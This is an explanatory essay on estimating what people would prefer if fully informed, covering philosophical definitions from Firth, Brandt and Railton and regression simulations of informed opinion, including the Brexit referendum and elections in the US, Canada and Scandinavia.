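# Estimating what people would want if they were fully informed

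## What is a full-information preference, and why try to measure one?

A full-information preference is what a person would want if they had all the relevant facts and had reasoned well about them. Moral philosophers have used the idea to explain what makes an action right, or what makes something good for someone. Political theorists use a version of it to ask whether citizens' survey answers match the opinions they would hold if they knew more. Nobody can observe such a preference, because nobody has all the facts. Political scientists have built two substitutes, a statistical simulation of a better-informed public and the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people learn about an issue, discuss it and are then surveyed again. The idea also appears in work on artificial intelligence, most directly in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful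 AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further.

American opinion on foreign aid shows why someone might want to know what people would want if they were fully informed. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,322 US adults what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The average guess was 26%. The true figure is about 1%, and only 11% got it right. At first, 58% said the country was spending too much on aid. After KFF told them the real figure, 34% said so, and the share answering "too little" rose from 11% to 28%. Republicans, who had made the highest guesses, also had the largest drop in "too much" answers, at 31 percentage points.

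Suppose one of the people who switched thinks aid should take about 5% of the budget. She will answer "too much" while she believes the figure is 26% and "too little" once she learns it is 1%, though the amount she wants hasn't changed. Her first answer was sincere, but it was a poor guide to what she wanted. The third of the sample who still said "too much" after hearing the figure are harder to interpret, because the survey doesn't show whether they considered it and still objected to aid or didn't take it in.

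It also matters which facts people get. Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) found much the same mistake, with 35% of respondents guessing that aid took at least a fifth of the budget. Shalal, who covered the poll for Reuters, reported that support for aid rose from 54% to 70% after voters heard the 1% figure and a briefing on what aid had accomplished. That briefing was favourable, and one on failed aid projects might have lowered support. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026), at Florida State University, drew on decades of data and concluded that accurate information about aid spending does not necessarily change people's views. So a survey can show what happens when people learn one fact, or a few that somebody has picked. Long before pollsters did, philosophers worked on the separate question of what people would think if they knew all the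 facts.

### From the ideal observer to the ideal adviser

Roderick Firth's 1952 version of the idea is the best-known modern one, according to *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006). Firth proposed that calling an action right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-ethical fact. According to an online entry on the theory from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the observer is also omnipercipient (able to picture everything vividly at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge is restricted to non-ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. Firth accepted that such an observer was far from human, and wrote that a plausible description of it would be "a partial description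 of God" (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*).

Kawall stresses that such a definition supplies a standard of rightness without instructing anyone to imagine being omniscient before making a decision. To use the standard, people only need to predict the observer's reactions reliably, much as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Attempts to measure informed opinion depend on the same distinction, because a researcher does not have to produce a fully informed public to estimate what one would think.

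Firth's observer judges from no particular person's point of view, whereas Richard Brandt defined rational preferences separately for each person. In his lecture *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, Brandt (1963) called a preference rational for a person if he would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all available relevant knowledge vividly in mind and without making a logical mistake. The knowledge must be vivid because people can know a fact and give it no weight. Brandt's example is someone who prefers a smaller good today to a larger one later, simply because the later one is harder to imagine. He thought questions about such preferences were clear, and "broadly rational and scientific procedures" could presumably answer them, though often without certainty.

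Brandt later described a procedure for testing desires, slightly misleadingly called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, sets out the version in Brandt's 1979 book. The person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Only the information may influence the desire, which rules out deference to somebody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. The test applies even to things that people want for their own sake. As Brandt acknowledged, it counts a desire as rational if the person learned it so early and so firmly that no information could shift it.

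In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. What A+ wants for himself is no guide to what is good for A. For example, A may badly need more information, but A+ has no use for it because he already has it all. So Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position.

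Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, and for Railton that is what it means to say that Lonnie has an interest in drinking them. The claim is true because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, and imagining Lonnie-Plus is a way to identify those facts.

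### The political version and its formula

Lonnie's mistake mainly hurts Lonnie, but when many citizens are mistaken about the budget, their mistakes affect polls and elections. Political theorists have defined informed preferences with this in mind. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, defined a person's interest as whatever that person would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of what it would be like to experience that choice and its main alternatives. Jane Mansbridge used the term "enlightened preferences" for the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each option. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who studied what Americans know about politics, went further and tried to estimate informed opinions from survey data.

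The practical worry behind this work is that knowledge is unevenly spread. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus asks whether opinion surveys accurately convey the voices and interests of a society in which few people know much about public affairs. He argues that the way knowledge is distributed can make survey results reflect some people's opinions disproportionately. For example, if poorer citizens know less about a tax than richer citizens do, their answers may reflect their interests less closely, even when the survey counts everyone equally. An estimate of informed opinion would show how much it differs from the opinion surveyed. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, would go further, letting everyone vote and then applying a statistical model to the votes to estimate what an informed electorate would have chosen.

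The most exact statement of the political idea comes from researchers who work on deliberative polls. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, place a person's attitude to a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is complete opposition, 1 is complete support and 0.5 is neutral. Call the attitude the person actually has A. The person's full-consideration attitude, A\*, is the one they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and the definition makes it the attitude that fits their own values and interests most closely. The appropriateness of the actual attitude is then its closeness to A\*:

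appropriateness = 1 − |A − A\*|

Suppose a voter's support for foreign aid is A = 0.2 and her full-consideration attitude is A\* = 0.7. The appropriateness of her attitude is 1 minus the distance between the two, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. She then learns the true size of the aid budget and moves to 0.45, which raises appropriateness to 0.75. If a documentary then moves her to 0.95, she has overshot A\*, and appropriateness is still 0.75. A large change of opinion is therefore not necessarily an improvement. A lack of change is not necessarily a failure either, because someone who starts close to A\* may learn a great deal and hold the same view for better reasons.

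Averages can mislead too. Suppose two people both sit at 0.5 because they have never thought about the matter, but their full-consideration attitudes are 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 either way, yet each person is 0.4 away from where they would end up. Luskin and colleagues therefore compare groups on the spread of opinion as well as the average, which would reveal the difference here because the two actual attitudes have no spread while the full-consideration attitudes are far apart.

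All of these calculations assume a value for A\*, and no study has one. Luskin and colleagues say that "we never know" it, that even estimating it can be tricky, and that they need only posit that it exists. Researchers can see the voter move from 0.2 to 0.45, but they can't tell from the survey data whether she has improved. She has if her A\* is 0.7, but if it is 0.1, her appropriateness has fallen from 0.9 to 0.65.

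### Facts, reflection and values

Being fully informed also takes more than knowing facts such as the size of the aid budget, because a person can know a fact and not use it. In the KFF survey, 47% of respondents thought that closing USAID, the agency that handled much of American aid, was likely to reduce the federal deficit significantly. Someone might learn that aid is 1% of the budget and still believe this until she connects the two. To do that, she needs to reflect on what she already knows rather than read another fact sheet.

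If a voter comes to care more about strangers abroad, her values have changed in a way that neither the budget figure nor sound reasoning obviously required. The philosophical and political definitions differ in how they treat values. Luskin and colleagues hold a person's values and interests fixed and ask which policy serves them, though they allow that discussion may help people see those values more clearly. Brandt tests the desires themselves, so full information might leave a person with different basic wants. Firth's observer is disinterested from the start, so a selfish person's informed preference could be far from the observer's verdict. Railton lets A+ advise A on A's own good, and accepts that for some people this may include things that others find unappetising.

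Anyone who wants to estimate an informed preference has to decide, at least implicitly, what to hold fixed about the person. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, a statistical model that holds nothing constant gives the average effect of knowledge across everybody, which reveals little about what any particular person would think, while one that holds all of a person's attitudes constant rules out any change in them. He proposes holding fixed the person's demographic profile, along with things like party and religion that stand in for broad commitments, and letting policy opinions vary. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on a judgment about which traits make someone the person they are, and somebody who thinks better information would change people's party would choose differently.

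### Two stand-ins

In a footnote, Railton suggested two ways one might work out what A+ would want. People often have a fair idea of how someone's desires would change if one of his beliefs changed, so a long series of these small steps might show what A+ would want, provided that their order makes no difference. The second way relies on the fact that people with different beliefs tend to differ in their desires in regular ways. A good enough theory of that pattern would let one calculate what A+ would want directly from facts about A. Railton attached a "big if" to each suggestion. The two empirical methods resemble his suggestions quite closely.

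To simulate informed opinion, researchers ask a sample of people about policies, test their general political knowledge, and use a regression model to estimate how everyone would have answered with a top score. Ahlstrom-Vij did this with a survey of 2,194 people in the UK and estimated support for remaining in the European Union at 54.5%, compared with the 49.4% that respondents had reported. Such a figure is a good stand-in for what people would want if fully informed only if the test measures knowledge that matters for the policy, and knowing who holds which office may not be that kind of knowledge. The differences between high and low scorers also have to come from what they know, rather than from other traits of people who do well on political quizzes. The model doesn't directly account for reflection, though it may do so indirectly if knowledgeable people have also reflected more.

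A deliberative poll moves real people a small step closer to being fully informed. Organisers survey a random sample, give it balanced briefings, let it discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. This at least gives people an occasion to reflect. To treat the results as a good stand-in for fully informed preferences, organisers have to show that the participants resemble the wider public, learned something relevant, and changed their minds because of the arguments and evidence. Deference to the confident or better-educated members of a group would be the sort of influence that Brandt excluded. A few days of discussion also fall well short of unlimited reflection, so opinions should at least shift in the direction that further learning would move them. Railton warned that giving people the information needed to find out their informed wants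 may also disturb the psychology one hopes to measure. He compared this to interference from a measuring instrument, and thought it a reason to be cautious about such measurements but not to give up on them.

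## How is informed opinion simulated from survey data?

Simulating informed opinion takes only one survey, and nobody who answers it has to learn anything. The survey needs questions about policies or votes, questions about people's backgrounds, and a short political quiz. The big American and British election studies have long included all three, so researchers can apply the method to old elections as well as new ones. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied it to policy questions from the American surveys of 1988 and 1992. The steps are:

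1. Ask a sample of people what they prefer, who they are and some factual questions about politics.
2. Fit a regression model that estimates how likely a person is to support a policy, given that person's knowledge score and background.
3. Change every respondent's knowledge score to the highest one, and leave the rest of their data alone.
4. Use the model to predict each respondent's support again.
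5. Average the new predictions to get the simulated informed opinion.
6. Subtract the support that people actually reported. The difference is the information effect for the public as a whole.

The method compares people who have similar backgrounds but know different amounts about politics. If well-informed pensioners support a tax more often than badly informed pensioners, the model raises its prediction for the badly informed ones. As Ahlstrom-Vij points out, this is different from assuming that everyone would come to agree with the best-informed citizens.

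### A public with two groups

Suppose a public consists of two groups, A and B, and a quiz sorts people in both into informed and uninformed. A pollster asks them all whether they support a policy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the group who are informed | 30% | 60% |
| Support among the informed | 40% | 70% |
| Support among the uninformed | 60% | 50% |

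In Group A, support for the policy is 40% among 30% of people and 60% among the other 70%, which makes 54% overall. The same calculation for Group B gives 62%. Since Group A is 60% of the public and Group B is 40%, the pollster calculates that 57.2% of the public would support the policy.

Researchers simulate informed opinion by assuming that the uninformed members of each group would think like its informed members. Support is then 40% in Group A and 70% in Group B, or 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52% in the whole public. The information effect is a drop of 5.2 percentage points.

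Polling only the informed would give 57.1% support, compared with 52% in the simulation. Informed members of Group A are 18% of the public and informed members of Group B are 24%, so Group B makes up 57% of informed respondents but only 40% of the public. Its high support raises the poll's figure, whereas the simulation keeps each group at its true size. In this example, polling only the informed gives almost exactly the same result as polling everyone. A pollster who compared the two might conclude that information made no difference, even though it would change every uninformed person's chance of supporting the policy by 20 points.

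Some surveys come close to polling only informed people. They use filter questions hard enough that many people answer "don't know", and analysts then ignore those people. Althaus objects, as does Ahlstrom-Vij after him, that the people excluded come mostly from certain demographic groups, and that the remaining respondents may not share those people's needs and values.

The example also shows why researchers report information effects for individuals separately from the effect on the public as a whole. Uninformed people make up 58% of this public, and each of them moves by 20 points, so the average movement per person is 11.6 points. But Group A's uninformed members move down and Group B's move up, so these shifts partly cancel and the public as a whole drops by 5.2 points.

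### The equation

With only two groups, a table is enough. But surveys record a dozen or more traits, and just five of them (five age bands, five levels of education, five income bands, two sexes and eleven regions) make 2,750 combinations. Most would contain one person or nobody, so there would be no informed counterpart to compare with. Regression avoids this problem by estimating what each trait contributes to a person's opinion and adding up the contributions.

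The model that Althaus used, and that the political scientist Martin Gilens later adopted, has this form for a person *i*:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b·Kᵢ + Σ cⱼ·Dᵢⱼ + Σ dⱼ·(Kᵢ × Dᵢⱼ)

On the left, pᵢ is the probability that the person supports the policy. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 while log-odds can take any value. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has about 0.85, and 40% has about −0.41.

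On the right, Kᵢ is the person's knowledge score and each Dᵢⱼ is one of their demographic traits, such as being a woman or having a degree. The constant a is the log-odds for someone who scores zero and has none of these traits. The coefficient b is the difference a point of knowledge makes to the log-odds for someone with none of the traits, and each cⱼ is the difference trait j makes among people who score zero. In the interaction terms at the end, each dⱼ is how much more or less a point of knowledge matters for people with trait j.

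In the example above, let K be 1 for informed people and 0 for uninformed people, and let D be 1 for members of Group B. Support for the policy is 60% among uninformed members of Group A, so a is 0.41. It is 40% among informed members of Group A, so b is −0.81. Among uninformed members of Group B it is 50%, so c is −0.41. Among informed members of Group B it is 70%, so d must be 1.66, because 0.41 − 0.81 − 0.41 + 1.66 = 0.85.

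Without the interaction term, the model gives knowledge the same effect on the log-odds of support in both groups. Fitting this simpler model to the same public gives a simulated informed opinion of 55.6% instead of 52%. It also shows support in Group B falling with knowledge, from 64% among the uninformed to 61% among the informed, when it actually rises from 50% to 70%. This happens because the model applies an average effect to both groups, and that average is influenced more by Group A.

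Once the model is fitted, the researcher replaces every Kᵢ with the highest value on the knowledge measure. For a quiz, this is normally a perfect score, which some respondents will have achieved. Larry Bartels, who simulated informed votes in American presidential elections, used interviewers' ratings of how informed each person seemed. He gave the ratings values from 0.05 to 0.95, then made his predictions for a score of 1.0, which nobody in the data had. This short extrapolation assumes that the relationship between knowledge and votes continues past 0.95. Predictions based on a quiz can also involve extrapolation within a group. If hardly anyone in a poor rural area gets every question right, the prediction for informed people there depends mostly on how knowledge relates to opinion elsewhere.

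A top score also indicates less knowledge when the quiz is easy. The worked example in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, a guide to software for running these simulations, uses data from a British online panel. Being "fully informed" in that example means answering all four quiz questions correctly, which about 46% of respondents did.

### The 2016 referendum

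Ahlstrom-Vij's model of the 2016 Brexit referendum uses the British Election Study's face-to-face survey from 2017. Of its 2,194 respondents, 902 said they had voted Remain, 893 said Leave, 348 said they had not voted and 51 didn't know. For the main model, he excluded anyone who did not report voting for either side or whose answers were incomplete. This left 1,467 people, of whom 49.4% had voted Remain, slightly more than the 48.1% in the referendum.

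The survey tested knowledge with six true-or-false statements, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) list in *As We Like It*, a later analysis of the same survey. The statements cover when polling stations close, whether parliamentary candidates must pay a deposit, whether only taxpayers can vote, whether the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, whether parliamentary committees include members of different parties, and whether there are about 100 members of Parliament. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen defend such questions as a sign of whether someone knows the things that competent voting requires. People who do well on such tests also tend to strike interviewers as well informed and to take part in politics more. But none of the six statements concerns the European Union, so someone could get them all right without knowing what the EU's single market was.

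For his own model, Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two of the six statements as too easy. He scored answers to the other four using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's underlying ability from which questions they got right. He chose this over counting correct answers because two people can get the same number right even though one of them answered harder questions. On a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a perfect set of answers earned 0.83. The simulated voter is therefore less than one standard deviation better informed than the average respondent, far short of the unlimited information in the philosophical definitions.

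Respondents with higher scores were more likely to have voted Remain than other people with similar backgrounds. When Ahlstrom-Vij raised every score to 0.83 and averaged the new predictions, Remain's share rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, an information effect of 5.1 points. That calculation assumes every informed person votes for one side or the other. He also fitted a version in which people could abstain. Its estimate for Remain was 55%, and the share of respondents voting rose from 87% to 93%.

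As far as Ahlstrom-Vij's description shows, the model has no interactions and estimates a single coefficient for knowledge. In the model, knowledge therefore shifts the log-odds towards Remain by the same amount for a young Londoner as for a retired Welsh farmer. If learning about politics made some groups keener to leave, the results would not show it, because the model averages the effect across groups, as the simpler model did with Group B.

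### Which traits to hold fixed

The simulation holds constant people's age, gender, ethnic group, religion, region, education, work, income, living situation, marital status, trade union membership and party attachment. For example, a retired Conservative who left school at 16 keeps those characteristics, but the simulation treats her as if she had answered the quiz correctly. Althaus held a similar list constant in his American models and added characteristics such as home ownership and whether people had children.

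Researchers hold traits fixed both to keep the simulated person recognisable and to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of other things informed people have in common. These two aims do not always require fixing the same traits. Education, for example, makes people more likely to know how Parliament works and may also affect how they feel about the EU for reasons unrelated to Parliament. Statisticians call such a trait a confounder. If the model left education out, differences that came from going to university would appear as effects of knowledge.

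A model shouldn't necessarily control for everything that predicts a vote, because doing so can hide the effect of knowledge. Suppose that people who learn more about politics become less worried about immigration, and that less worried people vote Remain more often. Of 100 informed voters, 70 are unworried, and of 100 uninformed voters, 40 are. In both groups, 80% of the unworried and 30% of the worried vote Remain, so Remain gets 65 votes from the informed and 50 from the uninformed. This 15-point gap disappears if a researcher compares only people with the same level of worry, because knowledge affects votes in this example only by changing how worried people are.

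The same thing happens, to some extent, with any attitude that knowledge can change. A variable that knowledge influences and that in turn influences the vote is called a mediator. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore kept most attitudes out of the main model, and gave particular attention to authoritarianism. He accepts that people may be born with a disposition towards it, but thinks that what they learn affects whether they express it in their politics.

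Ahlstrom-Vij ran the model twice more on the same respondents and quiz scores to see how much the choice of controls mattered. Without party and union membership, which are partly attitudes, the estimate for Remain rose to 55.7%, an information effect of 6.3 points. With those controls restored and a measure of authoritarianism added, the estimate fell to 51.9%, an effect of 2.5 points. The authoritarianism measure came from questions about whether young people respect traditional British values, whether some crimes deserve the death penalty and whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences.

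If political knowledge makes people less authoritarian, the lower figure of 2.5 points leaves out part of knowledge's effect. But people with authoritarian attitudes may simply pay less attention to politics, in which case the main model's figure of 5.1 points wrongly includes a difference in outlook that already existed. A single survey can't show which explanation is right because it records attitudes and knowledge at the same moment.

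Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, which here gives an effect of a little under five points. An average is useful when nobody has much reason to prefer one model to another. But the disagreement here is over whether authoritarianism is a cause of political ignorance or partly a result of it, and averaging doesn't settle that.

Party is a similar case. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model holds it fixed, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen treat it as a probable mediator, since people who learn where the parties stand may switch parties. They therefore prefer the model without it, though they report both. The choice changes the result by only about one point in each paper, although the earlier comparison also removed union membership.

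### Different models of the same survey

Other choices made a larger difference. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimated that an informed electorate would have given Remain 57.8% of the vote with party held fixed and 58.7% without. They put the information effect at 9.7 and 10.6 points respectively, about double the earlier estimate from the same survey.

They changed several things at once. They used all six quiz statements and counted as informed only the 26% of respondents who got them all right. They filled in missing answers statistically instead of dropping the people who skipped questions. They measured the effect against the official 48.1% rather than the votes their respondents reported, so the estimated effect could include any mismatch between the sample and the electorate. They also gave more weight to people whose knowledge was unusual for their background. If only one in ten people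 of a certain age, sex, income and education is informed, that person counts about ten times, to stand in for the other nine. This weighting is meant to make the informed and uninformed groups alike in background, as random assignment would.

This weighting can make a result depend heavily on a few people. One respondent in the analysis received a weight of 120, when the average was 2. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen checked that person's answers, found them odd but not clearly wrong, and cut the weight to 48, the next highest in the sample. After this sensible precaution, the respondent still counted as much as 24 average respondents.

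### What 67 parameters ask of 1,467 people

Ahlstrom-Vij's main referendum model has 14 variables but estimates 67 numbers from the data, because a variable with several categories needs a coefficient for each category except one, which serves as the point of comparison. A variable for eleven regions, for example, needs ten coefficients. Party, education and work status also have several categories.

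Ahlstrom-Vij cites a rule of thumb that estimating each of these numbers takes at least ten respondents. That means at least 670 here, though he says one would ideally want many more. The sample of 1,467 provides about 22 for each number. But a common category may contain hundreds of respondents and a small religious group only a handful, so the rule also requires at least ten people in the rarest category. With fewer, that category's coefficient may mostly reflect who happened to answer the survey. For a model this complex, he would not try to simulate an election with fewer than 1,000 voters.

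Adding interactions would require a much larger sample. Of the model's 67 numbers, all but the constant and the knowledge coefficient describe people's backgrounds, and letting knowledge work differently for each of those 65 would add another 65. The model would then have 132 numbers to estimate, and the rule of thumb would require 1,320 respondents, which the referendum sample would barely meet. Each background category would also need both well-informed and badly informed members so that they could be compared. Without interactions, the simulation cannot show groups moving in opposite directions, but in a small sample interactions can also produce differences between groups that are only noise.

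It is hard to say how precise the final figure of 54.5% is. In the main referendum model, the link between knowledge and voting Remain was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but that p-value applies to only one of the 67 coefficients used to produce the figure. According to Ahlstrom-Vij's guide, there is no established way to calculate a confidence interval for an estimate like this. His software gives a rough one by drawing 1,000 new samples from the model's predictions and measuring how much their average varies. The software doesn't refit the model for each sample, so the interval leaves out uncertainty in the coefficients. It also leaves out uncertainty about which controls to use and how to define being informed. In the referendum analysis, those choices moved the estimate for Remain between 51.9% and 58.7%.

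## What do simulations of an informed public find?

Many political scientists expected information effects to be close to zero. They accepted that most people know little about politics, but gave two reasons to think this makes little difference to how people vote.

The first is that voters use shortcuts. Someone who has never read a tax plan can still vote for the party that usually looks after people like her. The political scientist Samuel Popkin gave an example from 1976, when President Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters good reason to doubt that Ford understood them. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, agrees that the test was easy to apply but doubts that it was reliable. Neither he nor Popkin knows whether Ford was less sensitive to these voters' concerns than Ronald Reagan, his rival for the nomination.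 Arthur Lupia had better evidence, from California's 1988 ballot measures on insurance reform. *Impact of political knowledge on the voting decision* summarises his finding as less informed voters using shortcuts to reach a correct decision efficiently. Knowing which measures the insurance industry supported helped them do this.

The second reason is that mistakes may cancel out. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters are informed and prefer candidate X to candidate Y by 18 to 12. The other 70 guess, so about 35 of them vote each way. X wins by 53 to 47, as the informed voters wanted. But guesses cancel out only if they don't lean towards one candidate. If 42 of the 70 choose Y because they recognise the name, Y wins by 54 to 46.

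A simulation can test both arguments. If shortcuts work, giving everyone a top score on the knowledge test should hardly change anyone's predicted vote. If shortcuts fail but voters' mistakes cancel out, individual predicted votes should change while the overall result stays about the same.

### Presidential elections

In *Uninformed votes*, Bartels (1996) ran this test on the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, and both arguments failed. On average, a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's prediction for a fully informed person of the same background. Bartels later described actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and a coin flip. For example, a voter who would have an 80% chance of choosing the Democrat if fully informed might actually have a 65% chance. Shortcuts may have brought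 voters closer to their informed votes than guessing would, but they left a large gap.

Only some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Democratic candidates did almost two points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and incumbents did almost five points better.

Effects of this average size would not have changed the winner in any of the six elections. The closest was in 1976, when Jimmy Carter beat the incumbent, Gerald Ford, by two points. With better-informed voters, Carter would have lost almost two points as a Democrat but gained almost five as a challenger, so he would have won by more.

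A later study of the four elections from 1992 to 2004 extended Bartels's model by letting people abstain. In its simulations, more knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened people's existing preferences. Few people switched candidates, and the switches largely canceled out. The higher turnout still helped Democratic candidates in two of the four elections.

The two studies also count changes differently, which weakens the apparent support for the cancelling argument. Bartels compared probabilities, so a voter whose chance of choosing the Democrat falls from 70% to 60% adds ten points to the average movement. The later study assigned each person to their most likely option, so the same voter stays with the Democrat. A model that counts this way can show few people switching even when many have become less certain of their choice. The turnout result is harder to dismiss. A simulation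 that includes only people who voted leaves out those who might have voted if they were better informed.

Neither study shows whether the changed votes would have been better. Testing this requires a separate measure of what each voter wants from a politician. Nordin used Swedish surveys that recorded the preferences of both voters and politicians. Uninformed voters were significantly worse than informed ones at voting for politicians who shared their preferences, and their errors did not cancel out. Nordin estimated that full information would have changed the ruling majority in almost 5% of municipalities, or about 14 of Sweden's 290. Popa used American election surveys in a thesis and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Information had at best a small effect on people's ability to choose the right candidate, and simulating better-informed voters did not increase the share who chose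 correctly.

Both results may be right. An American presidential election usually comes down to two well-known candidates with familiar party labels, so shortcuts should work well. Choosing among several parties on a municipal council probably takes more knowledge.

### Opinions on policy

Althaus found larger effects on survey questions about policy than Bartels found on votes. Policy questions often come without a party label, so respondents have fewer shortcuts. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, simulated informed opinion in Althaus's 2003 book differed from surveyed opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals.

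The individual figure is larger because people move in both directions, as Groups A and B did in the earlier example, and about half of the individual movement cancels out. If everyone moved by exactly 12.8 points, for example, a net change of 6.5 points would require about 75 people in every 100 to move one way and 25 the other (0.75 × 12.8 − 0.25 × 12.8 = 6.4). This split is only illustrative, because people move by different amounts on different questions.

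With two options, a shift of 6.5 points can reverse a majority only if support starts between 43.5% and 56.5% and the shift favours the minority. Even so, Althaus found that changes large enough to alter the apparent majority or plurality happened "quite frequently". On the questions he classed as about governance, correcting for information effects changed the collective preference nearly half the time. If the model separated the effect of knowledge from other traits of knowledgeable people, politicians who relied on the original polls would often have been wrong about which side an informed public favoured.

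Individual effects were largest among people who had not finished high school, poor people and people in rural areas, and smallest among graduates, the affluent, and people in cities and suburbs. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as a sign that the quizzes measure real political knowledge, since the groups one would expect to be less informed move further. But the method itself produces some of this pattern, because it can't change the answers of anyone who already has a top score, and it raises the scores of people who got every question wrong the most. Even so, if the model is right, the poll answers of poorer and less educated people differ most from what they would say if they knew more.

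### Elections with more than two parties

Researchers have repeated the simulations in countries where voters choose among several parties. *Information, visibility and elections* (Blais and colleagues, 2009) studied Canada, and *A Matter of Fact?* (Oscarsson, 2007) studied Sweden. *Changing Patterns in the Impact of Information on Party Choice* (Hansen, 2009) compared two Danish elections held 34 years apart. *What Would Happen If We Were Better Informed?* (Bhatti, 2010) looked at elections to the European Parliament in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Most of the figures below come from Ahlstrom-Vij's summary in *Political Knowledge*.

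| Study | Elections | Size of the effect | Change in the overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blais and colleagues | Six in Canada | 2.3 points on average across parties | Likely in one election |
| Oscarsson | Six in Sweden, 1985–2002 | Average net gain of 2.7 points for parties of the right | Likely in two elections |
| Hansen | Two in Denmark, 1971 and 2005 | Larger than in similar American studies | Significant consequences for party choice in both |
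| Bhatti | Three European Parliament elections | 3.5 points on average across parties | At most a moderate shift between left and right blocs |

Hansen suggests that information matters more when there are more parties. One explanation is that voters can more easily find another party with similar policies. A Swede who learns more about the parties of the left can switch from the Social Democrats to a smaller party with similar policies, but a dissatisfied American Democrat has to switch to the Republicans or stay at home. Bhatti's results fit this explanation. In two cases a party's simulated vote differed from its actual vote by more than ten points, with a social democratic party losing and a liberal one gaining. But the balance between the blocs changed much less, so much of the switching must have been between neighbouring parties.

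An average change of two or three points in the vote may still decide which parties can form a government. Arnold (2012), in *The electoral consequences of voter ignorance*, simulated better-informed electorates in 27 democracies and concluded that many of these countries would have had governments with a different composition.

In *The Implication of Political Knowledge on Aggregate Election Results*, Larsson (2022) studied Swedish elections held between 2009 and 2014. Information had no larger effect on party choice in European Parliament elections than in national ones, even though voters tend to follow European elections less closely. Its effect in European elections seemed to weaken after 2009. Larsson tentatively suggests that the euro crisis made the EU a more prominent political issue and that voters learned more about it.

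### Does ignorance help the familiar candidate?

In Canada, Blais and colleagues found an information effect in three of the six elections, and each time the lack of information helped the Liberal Party. They attribute this to how visible the parties were. Less informed people voted like better-informed ones when all the parties were reasonably visible, but they were less likely to support a party that was hardly visible, apparently because they considered fewer options.

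Bartels had suggested that incumbents may benefit in a similar way, because people may be reluctant to vote for a candidate they know little about. Familiarity might also explain part of the Swedish result. The Social Democrats were the country's largest party throughout the period Oscarsson studied, so knowledge may have drawn voters away from the best-known party rather than from the left as such. This is harder to argue for Denmark in 2005, when the largest party was on the right.

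Recent American polling doesn't fit the idea that ignorance protects incumbents. Morris's *The less voters knew, the more they liked Trump in 2024* uses a January 2026 poll in which respondents had to name the party controlling each house of Congress. About a quarter of 2024 voters got at least one answer wrong. These low-knowledge voters had backed Donald Trump, the challenger to the party in office, by 11 points, while the rest had favoured Kamala Harris, the sitting vice president, by two.

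Those figures put Trump ahead by a little over one point among all the voters in the poll. If everyone had voted like the high-knowledge group, Harris would have led by two points. This calculation is much cruder than a simulation because it doesn't adjust for low-knowledge voters also being younger, poorer and less educated. But the difference between the groups had nearly disappeared by the time of the poll, when low-knowledge voters disapproved of Trump by 13 points and high-knowledge voters by 14.

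Morris argues that people who follow politics less closely have weaker loyalties and tend to punish whoever is in power when prices are high. If so, ignorance may help one incumbent and hurt the next, and Bartels's five points would be an average for the years he studied rather than a constant. The results of a simulation based on one election might then not hold for another, even in the same country and with the same quiz.

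### Which side would gain?

People on the left and the right often suspect that their opponents would change sides if they knew more, and each side could find a simulation to support this. Bartels's results suggest that ignorance helped American Democrats, and the right gained from knowledge in the Swedish and Danish simulations. But in Britain, knowledge increased support for remaining in the European Union, which was more popular on the left. Ahlstrom-Vij found this again in a much larger survey from March 2019, with an information effect of 4.3 points. Arnold found that left parties would have gained from a better-informed electorate in many of the 27 democracies, and that low-income voters were the most likely to switch. He treats this as provisional support for the old left-wing idea that more of the poor would vote for left parties if they knew more about politics.

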